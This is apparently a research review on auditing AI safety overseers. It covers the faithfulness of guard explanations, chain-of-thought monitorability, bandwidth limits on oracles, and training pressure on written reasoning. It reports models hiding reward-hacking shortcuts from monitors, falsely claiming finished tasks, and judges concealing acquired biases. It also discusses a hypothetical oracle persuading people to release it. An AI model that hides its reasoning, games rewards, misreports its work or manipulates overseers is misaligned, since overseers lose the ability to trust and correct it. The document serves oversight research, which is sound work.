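In the study, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain, which is the share of the predictors' errors that explanations removed, ranged from 11% to 37%. For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% would be a normalised gain of 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

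Unlike a cue test, this method doesn't require the auditor to suspect a particular cue. Suppose the example monitor follows the rule "A and B" and explains an alarm about a profane request with "This message asks for harmful instructions". A reader will expect the monitor to flag the polite version too, but it won't. Accurate predictions are evidence about which rule the monitor follows, but not about how it computes that rule.

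### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge?

An explanation might help a reader simply because it sets out a sensible way to think about the question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
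|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Around nine-tenths of the gain in prediction remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the original model's workings. A large gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, unless the auditor also tests an explanation from a model without that access.

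The difference of about 2 to 4 points was consistent across families. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to privileged self-knowledge, but there may be a simpler cause. If a model has learned to treat cholesterol as a major factor in heart disease, that will influence both its answers and its explanations, even if the model can't observe its own computation. An auditor would still learn something from the model's explanation that an outsider's explanation couldn't provide.

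Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. An auditor who had read only the stated principle would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

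The gain also varied by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas, probably the closest of the seven datasets to safety judgments. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of what the explanations failed to predict. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, while the explanations achieved 36%.

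These scores are averages over ordinary cases in which the models had no obvious incentive to hide anything, so an overseer that misbehaves on one rare kind of message could still get an excellent score.

### When the reader can't judge the reasoning

Even a detailed account of a model's reasoning helps only a reader who can evaluate it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight reasoning models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. A jury of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1 saw the code, the full chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

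The table compares the jury's grades with a human reviewer's. The last column shows how often calling every analysis correct would match the reviewer.

| Model that analysed the code | Analyses | Jury matches the reviewer | Always "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 59 | 42% | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 54 | 56% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 55% | 62% |

The jury was too lenient with bad analyses, grading only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In one that all three jurors accepted, DeepSeek-14B argued that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and then overflow it. The explanation is coherent, but this overflow can't happen because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

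Human experts did better than the jury with the same material. On the DeepSeek-14B analyses, the agreement between two experts was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jury's agreement with either expert was about 0.15.

Language models may still be able to do this job. Li and colleagues deliberately oversampled cases that the monitor got wrong. The jury slightly beat the baseline on the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In exploratory tests, a jury with models from three companies did better, at 71% against 53% for DeepSeek-14B and 81% against 65% for QwQ-32B, although one of its members returned usable votes on only about a quarter to a third of the cases. Li and colleagues also expect newer models to be better monitors. The experiment can't show whether reading the chain of thought helped,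 because it had no comparison jury that didn't see it.

The experiment does show that a monitor can fail because it can't judge the subject, even when it has the reasoning and a reference answer. A developer who assumed that unfaithful reasoning caused the failure might train the model to write more, which wouldn't help. Li and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning was faithful by removing a direction in DeepSeek-14B's internal states that tracked whether its text identified a flaw. This changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. That is only weak evidence that the model used what it wrote.

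A monitor can also succeed without learning anything from the reasoning. In another experiment, researchers told a model in its prompt that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. GPT-5.4 read the model's reasoning and answer along with the answer key, and correctly sorted all 22 test cases by whether the model had followed the professor. But the model's answer was wrong whenever it had followed the professor and correct whenever it had not, so GPT-5.4 could have sorted the cases by checking the answers against the key, without reading the reasoning.

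### True reasons that make bad advice

People who receive an unfavourable decision usually want to know what would change it, and a software agent whose action an overseer has blocked usually needs the same information. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows that a true reason often doesn't provide it.

In one case from the study, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it owns a suitable home. Either fact disqualifies the family. A language model explains that the family's assets are too high. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation. The family reduces its assets, applies again and is refused because of the home.

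Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing some of the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, would reverse the decision. When several reasons independently lead to a refusal, the explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from each. Citing a single reason is enough only if it shares a changeable fact with each of the others.

The study covered seven rule systems, from two access-control tools and from US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty language models received the rules, the request and the decision, and wrote a short explanation for an audit log. A program applied the rules exactly, so Arunkumar could compute whether each explanation was recourse-valid. The table shows how often they were.

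| Independent reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | 4 open models with extended reasoning | 5 leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The commercial models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling models to name every rule behind the refusal helped all 14 open models that had room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference.

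Recourse validity is a generous standard, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even a change it never suggests. When Arunkumar applied the changes that the three small models proposed in reply to that request, the changes led to approval for only 17% to 21% of the explanations.

Checking whether the stated reasons are true doesn't show whether an explanation is recourse-valid. For refusals with several reasons, explanations that named a true reason were no more likely to be recourse-valid than those that didn't. Arunkumar also had three language models rate the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings barely separated recourse-valid explanations from the rest (AUC 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing). When asked whether acting on the explanation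 would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, so this question also needs a capable judge.

These models were explaining the decisions of an outside program whose rules they could read. An overseer that explains its own verdict may have no exact rules to consult, and an auditor has no program that computes the right explanation. But the same logic applies to any decision with more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the example monitor flags a message if it asks for harm or contains profanity. For a message that does both, "This message asks for harmful instructions" is a true reason, but the monitor will still flag the message if the user removes the request.

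Such cases can also mislead an auditor who changes one detail at a time. Removing either the profanity or the harmful request alone from that message leaves the verdict the same, so neither seems to matter. The auditor has to remove both together or test messages that have only one of them. A counterfactual of the kind studied in *XAudit* avoids this problem because it gives a full set of changes that reverses the verdict.

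### Reading the reasoning of a watched model

The strongest evidence that written reasoning helps a reader comes from tests of monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises 13 evaluations that Guan and colleagues designed. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. There are three kinds of evaluation:

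- **Intervention:** the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to recognise when the change influenced the model.
- **Process:** the model solves a problem with only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to find one of them in the model's output. For one question about the speed of a muon, experts listed three combinations of physical principles that would lead to the answer.
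- **Outcome:** the researchers can establish independently what the model did. If it passes the tests for an impossible programming task, it must have tampered with them.

In intervention evaluations, as in cue tests, nobody can tell for certain which individual answers the change caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint is responsible for at least 60 of those 85 points, so the researchers require the monitor to report an influence in at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of these answers. The true share may be higher. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses among four options otherwise, the hint determined 94% of these answers, and a monitor could miss almost a quarter of the real cases and still meet the requirement.

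The overall score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, one that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that always raises the alarm scores 0.

In Guan and colleagues' study, the usual monitor was GPT-5 Thinking. It did much better when it read only a model's chain of thought than when it read only the model's actions and final answers, and it generally did best when it read all three. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and monitorability was generally quite low when the chain of thought was short or absent.

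Reading a model's reasoning didn't always reveal what it had done. When tools failed and a model falsely claimed to have finished its task, its chain of thought sometimes contained no sign of the lie. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a simple lie needs no written reasoning. Monitors also did very poorly at detecting whether a model judging a personal dispute had sided with the user.

### From the watched model to the overseer

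OpenAI's finding is about the reasoning of the model being monitored, not the monitor's own reasoning. To apply it to an overseer, an auditor has to treat the overseer as the monitored model. Whether the overseer's reasoning is then equally informative depends on several conditions.

For written reasons to help an auditor, the overseer has to reason at some length before it gives its verdict, and the verdict has to depend on that reasoning. The verdict is less likely to depend on it when the decision is easy. The auditor also needs the original chain of thought, because a summary can leave out doubts and changes of mind.

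Written reasons help an auditor only if training has not taught the overseer to hide what matters. Guan and colleagues rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, mainly because the model wrote much less, and some of its chains of thought shrank to a single filler word such as "Weasel". Rewarding an overseer for reasons that people approve of is a different pressure, but it also acts directly on the text the auditor relies on.

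Finally, the auditor has to know what to look for and be able to judge the reasoning they find. OpenAI's monitors checked for specific things, such as the use of a hint. An auditor who suspects that a guard relies on profanity can search its reasoning for that, but can't search for a shortcut they don't suspect. If the guard assesses computer code, the auditor may also accept a wrong argument, as the jury did with the null characters.

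The gpt-oss-safeguard models meet some of these conditions by design. They reason from a written policy before they label, and they show the full chain of thought, on which OpenAI put no direct pressure. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the developer can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The report's safety evaluations test the models as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against, so these tests don't show whether the reasoning accounts for the labels.

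A written policy gives an auditor an additional test. If the guard flags a message and cites a rule, the auditor can delete that rule and resubmit the message. If the guard now passes it, the verdict depended on the rule. If the guard still flags it, either another rule also applies or the guard was relying on something other than the policy.

### Explanations on request

Writing reasons for every verdict is slow, and most verdicts are never audited. Some developers have therefore built guards that decide without writing any reasoning and explain their verdicts only when asked.

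*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) describes a guard that feeds its last internal state back in as its next input instead of writing a word. The 8-billion-parameter version takes fewer than two such steps on average, while GuardReasoner writes about 269 tokens of reasoning. RealGuard takes 57 milliseconds to reach a verdict, against GuardReasoner's 792, and has a slightly higher average F1 score (84.9 against 84.0).

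A separate model with about a billion parameters reads the conversation and the guard's internal states, then writes the explanations. Liu and colleagues trained it to reproduce shortened versions of the rationales in GuardReasoner's training data and prevented this training from altering the guard.

With this design, the stated reasons can again differ from the mechanism that produced the verdict. The guard learned to return correct labels, and the explainer learned to write text that resembles existing rationales. The explainer was not rewarded for finding out what the guard had relied on. If RealGuard had learned to flag harmful requests only when they were profane, the explainer could still write that the message asked for harmful instructions, because that would be the typical rationale in its training data.

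One of the paper's experiments shows that an acceptable explanation reveals little about the guard. Liu and colleagues trained explainers on different inputs and had another language model judge the results.

| What the explainer reads | Acceptable explanations, 3-billion-parameter guard | Acceptable explanations, 8-billion-parameter guard |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and internal states | 86% | 88% |
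| Internal states only | 38% | 59% |
| Conversation only | 84% | 84% |

The explainer in the last row was used for both guards and had no access to their internal states. Explainers with access produced acceptable explanations only 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Even that gain may not come from information about the guard's reasons. The internal states probably indicate which verdict the guard is about to give, and an explainer with that information can argue for that verdict. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations are not necessarily faithful and that a fluent explanation can support a wrong decision.

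*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes LR-Guard, a guard that connects the two tasks more closely. It is based on a teacher model that writes the best case for calling a message safe, the best case for calling it unsafe, and a comparison of the two. LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 learned tokens, which it processes in a single pass. It returns a verdict and the suspicious phrases in about half a second, while the teacher takes almost ten seconds. On request, additional weights turn the internal states at those tokens into text. Training for this reconstruction also changed the guard itself, encouraging its internal states to keep the information needed for the text.

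But LR-Guard learned to reconstruct the teacher's reasoning, not its own. One annotator compared its reconstructions with the teacher's text for 100 messages and found that all three parts kept their essential meaning in 72. In 15 cases, the reconstructed comparison contradicted LR-Guard's verdict. Some of these mismatches may come from the training method. When the teacher had misclassified a message, the developers trained LR-Guard on the correct label and stopped it from copying the teacher's final comparison internally. They describe no such exception for the text it learned to reconstruct.

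An auditor can at least notice when the explanation contradicts the verdict. The other 85 cases are harder to assess, because a model can reach the same conclusion as its teacher for a different reason.

The developers found evidence that the verdict depends on the internal states used to generate the explanation. When they replaced the states at the 32 tokens with those from a message with the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the correct answer. This doesn't show that the explanation describes how those states affected the verdict, and the developers acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model decides.

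An auditor could also question the overseer, if it can write. Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with the model's original reasoning still in its context. Monitors improved more when they read the reasoning the model wrote before answering the follow-up than when they saw only the answer. OpenAI concludes that models reveal more in their chain of thought than in what they tell the user. A short explanation on request resembles the follow-up answer, so an auditor who sees only the explanation may miss the more informative reasoning.

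The prediction test could show whether an explainer such as RealGuard's provides information about the guard beyond what the conversation provides. One group of readers would predict the guard's verdicts on related messages using explanations from the full explainer, and another would use explanations from the version that reads only the conversation. Both groups would also see the guard's original verdict, so the full explainer would gain no advantage by revealing it. If the groups did equally well, the guard's internal states would not have helped readers predict its behaviour.

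## When is it better for an overseer to say less?

An explanation that contains no information about a guard wastes an auditor's time. If it is also persuasive, it can do more damage, because the auditor may accept a wrong verdict they would have questioned had they seen only the label. A narrow output gives an overseer less room to persuade the auditor.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest possible reward by escaping from confinement, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises its reward will give such an answer, whatever the question.

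A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of permitted answers. In the most extreme version, people ask a single question and the oracle replies yes or no, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. To allow longer answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than that.

Asking an oracle a series of short questions works only if it receives a separate reward for each answer and gains nothing from what happens after later questions. Otherwise, it could give answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. If they ask two oracles for 5 bits each, the combined message may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking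 and rewarding the first half before running the second oracle. If people can check the halves only together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

The argument also requires every answer on the list to be safe, and an overseer's answers often aren't. If a monitor decides whether an agent's command may run, wrongly answering "safe" can let a harmful command through. Restricting the monitor to one bit limits what it can persuade people to do, but doesn't limit the harm from that mistake.

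Even a short answer can change the event it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that picks a stock, which then rises because investors buy it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that an oracle with more freedom of phrasing can more easily find a self-fulfilling prediction. A monitor's warning can instead prevent the event it predicts. If the deployer blocks a command that the monitor predicts will cause damage, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

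### Counting the possible messages

The table shows how many messages an overseer can choose from, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens for free text.

| Output | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no verdict | 1 | 2 |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Twenty yes/no fields | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 tokens of free text | about 1,561 | about 10^470 |

Most strings of 100 tokens are gibberish, but the readable ones far outnumber the combinations of values that twenty fields can take. In practice, people read each field as the answer to its own question, which leaves little room for persuasion, even though the fields together could encode any four-letter word.

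A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit, so twenty verdicts on separate messages can carry up to 20 bits. A monitor that screens thousands of messages a day therefore has low output bandwidth per message, but not in total. The protection from low bandwidth depends on the monitor's reward not linking one verdict to the next.

### How persuasive is free text?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far written conversation can change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

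The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and delayed its replies by about 92 seconds, similar to the debaters, it moved opinions by 4.2 points less. The number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI was then only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it, but those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so short messages can still be quite persuasive. The experiment changed length and speed together, but only length matters for a rationale, because an auditor can read it at any pace.

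Across human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely detect false claims, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors among the people a misaligned AI might try to influence, but didn't test this. They instructed their AI systems to persuade, and their participants gave opinions on policy in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. An auditor, by contrast, usually reads a single text about a case they can inspect. The results are still a reason not to trust a rationale more because it makes many points, and an auditor can avoid doing so by giving weight only to claims they have checked. The AI's effect faded from 12.9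 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that doesn't help an auditor who has to decide the same day.

### Pressure on what a model writes

Training can also make a rich output less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures, which concern shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Three things changed during training:

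- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Because the mentioned ones fell, anyone who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

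In a comparable run where the reward was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the reward's pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in March 2025: penalising "bad thoughts" taught models to keep their intentions out of the text.

Developers have repeatedly exposed models' reasoning to the reward function by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic didn't notice it for a long time.

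Such exposure doesn't always cause measurable damage. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning of several of its recent models during training, but found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, but describes a narrow effect that the tests could have missed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If one in a thousand of those attempts mentioned a goal of seeking power, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning while its general monitorability score stayed the same.

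### When rewarding good reasons carries the same risk

A reward for good rationales also makes some sentences more likely than others. If the rationales that get the highest reward don't describe the computation that gets the highest reward for verdicts, this creates the same risk as the pressure in Google's training run.

Suppose the people who label the example monitor's training data often overlook harmful requests that are polite. The reward for verdicts then favours the rule "A and B", but the reward for human-like reasons favours "This message asks for harmful instructions", which doesn't mention profanity. To earn both rewards, the monitor has to rely on profanity and leave it out of the rationale. The conflict disappears if the labels are correct and the data include enough polite requests, because a monitor that follows "A" can then describe its rule accurately and earn full reward.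 A reward for presentation alone, such as for short sentences, needn't create a conflict either, as long as the monitor still has room to state its real reasons.

Rewards for reasons can also be gamed in simpler ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that identified which keywords earned higher scores from a grader of rationales. It rewrote the prompt so that every rationale began with boilerplate full of those keywords, which raised the score without adding meaning. Training on such rewards can also make verdicts worse. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained judges for so long that the judges repeated the same criticisms, the reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell.

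*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tries to make training reward disclosure. During training, the prompt contains a cue that might influence the answer. Without seeing the reasoning, a language model checks whether the answer matches the one the cue was meant to produce. In a separate call, it checks whether the reasoning attributes the answer to the cue. The reward is highest if both are true and zero if neither is. By itself, this scheme rewards a model more for following a cue and admitting it than for ignoring the cue, so it could make an overseer easier to sway as well as more open.

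A developer can avoid direct pressure on the reasons by rewarding only the verdict, but the reasons may still be uninformative. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained language models as judges that divided a preference score between a Gemini answer and a Claude answer that people had rated equally good. They trained two versions of each judge, one that received the highest reward for an even split and one that received it for giving Gemini 0.9 and Claude 0.1. Neither reward depended on the reasoning.

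The judges trained on the biased reward gave scores closer to the 0.9/0.1 split in 93% to 100% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna read their reasoning and almost never detected the bias, getting between 0.01 and 0.04 on a monitorability score where random guessing gets 0.25. The judges' reasoning covered the task described in the prompt but didn't mention the bias they had acquired.

Yan and Hewitt improved the reasoning by telling the models what the training actually rewarded. Another language model inferred this from sample answers and their rewards, and the researchers added its description to the prompts during training. Across this task and two others, monitorability rose by an average of 0.24 or 0.42, depending on the measure. After this training, a judge's reasoning could include an explicit preference for Gemini "irrespective of content".

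### Acting on the label and logging the reasons

Developers can collect an overseer's reasons without letting them influence a decision by having the software act only on the label and store the reasons in a log for auditors. Users and agents then never see the text, so it can't persuade them. However, a blocked agent gets no help in finding a safer route, unlike one blocked by the Claude Code classifier.

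The log also has to stay out of the reward. Google's comparison run supports this part of the design, but Yan and Hewitt's judges show that it isn't enough to make the reasons informative. Developers also have to check that the log is actually kept out. OpenAI found its own lapses only after it built a system that automatically detects when graders have seen the reasoning. A developer who keeps retraining an overseer until its log looks clean still puts training pressure on the log, even if no reward function ever reads it.

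Logging doesn't protect the auditor from persuasion, but an auditor who isn't in a hurry can judge the case before opening the log.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On randomly chosen occasions, the system hides the answer, waits for the event and scores the prediction automatically. At all other times people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward, so it can't gain from manipulating them and its answers can be long.

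They tested the idea with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when its predictions stayed hidden, but not when they were made public, because publishing a prediction changed the profits. A developer could reward an overseer's verdicts in the same way, by comparing them with trusted labels. To reward rationales this way, the developer would need an automatic measure of whether they are faithful.

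### Fixed fields with cited evidence

An overseer can also point to evidence instead of describing it. Suppose a guard returns a verdict, the number of the relevant policy rule out of 16, and the start and end of a passage in a 1,000-word message. There are 500,500 possible passages, so the guard has about 16 million possible outputs, or about 24 bits, which is less than two tokens of free text can carry. The auditor reads the sender's words and the written policy, none of which the guard wrote.

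The auditor can test such a citation by submitting the cited passage alone. Suppose a monitor flags text only when it contains both a harmful request and profanity, but cites only the request. It won't flag the request by itself, so the auditor can infer that something outside the citation affected the original verdict. That could be the profanity, or it could be context that the passage needs to make sense.

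One compromise is to allow a little text in each field. In one prompt from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model must find flaws that a reward model wrongly rewards, without writing any analysis before its answer. For each flaw, it gives a name of three to eight words, a one- or two-sentence description that a judge could check on a single response, and the tags of the responses that show the flaw.

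Separate fields also let researchers locate an overseer's errors. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge gives a yes or no on each of several criteria in a single call. A stronger judge from another model family grades the same responses, and the researchers calculate the share of criteria that the first judge marked as satisfied but the stronger one rejected. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but the comparison shows which criteria to examine.

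Fields can't show a consideration that nobody listed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to satisfy a fixed list of criteria while getting worse on qualities that weren't listed, such as factual precision and conciseness. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the list, but preferred the original model when they compared answers without it.

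Requiring judges to cite evidence has had mixed effects on the stability of their verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues' small judges revised far fewer verdicts when they had to fix their quotations first, but Brown and colleagues found that asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 for specific evidence hardly helped it resist a false note. Neither experiment measured whether the citations help an auditor find faults.

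### Reasons for a sample of cases

An overseer can return just a label for most cases and give reasons only for a random sample. This avoids most of the computation that written reasoning requires. Suppose a guard screens a million messages and a flaw affects 1,000 of them. If auditors request reasons for 1% of messages, they can expect about ten affected cases, and the chance of getting none is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the flaw affects only 100 messages, that chance rises to 0.99^100, or 37%. The auditors also have to recognise the flaw. The sample must include messages that the guard passed, because any harmful messages it missed are among them.

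If the guard reasons before its verdict only in sampled cases, auditors are studying a different process from the one that handles everything else. If it gives reasons after the verdict, as RealGuard and LR-Guard do, those reasons may not reflect what produced the verdict. A small sample leaves auditors time for slower checks, such as removing the cited passage, changing suspected cues and resubmitting the message. These checks test the guard's behaviour without relying on its explanation.
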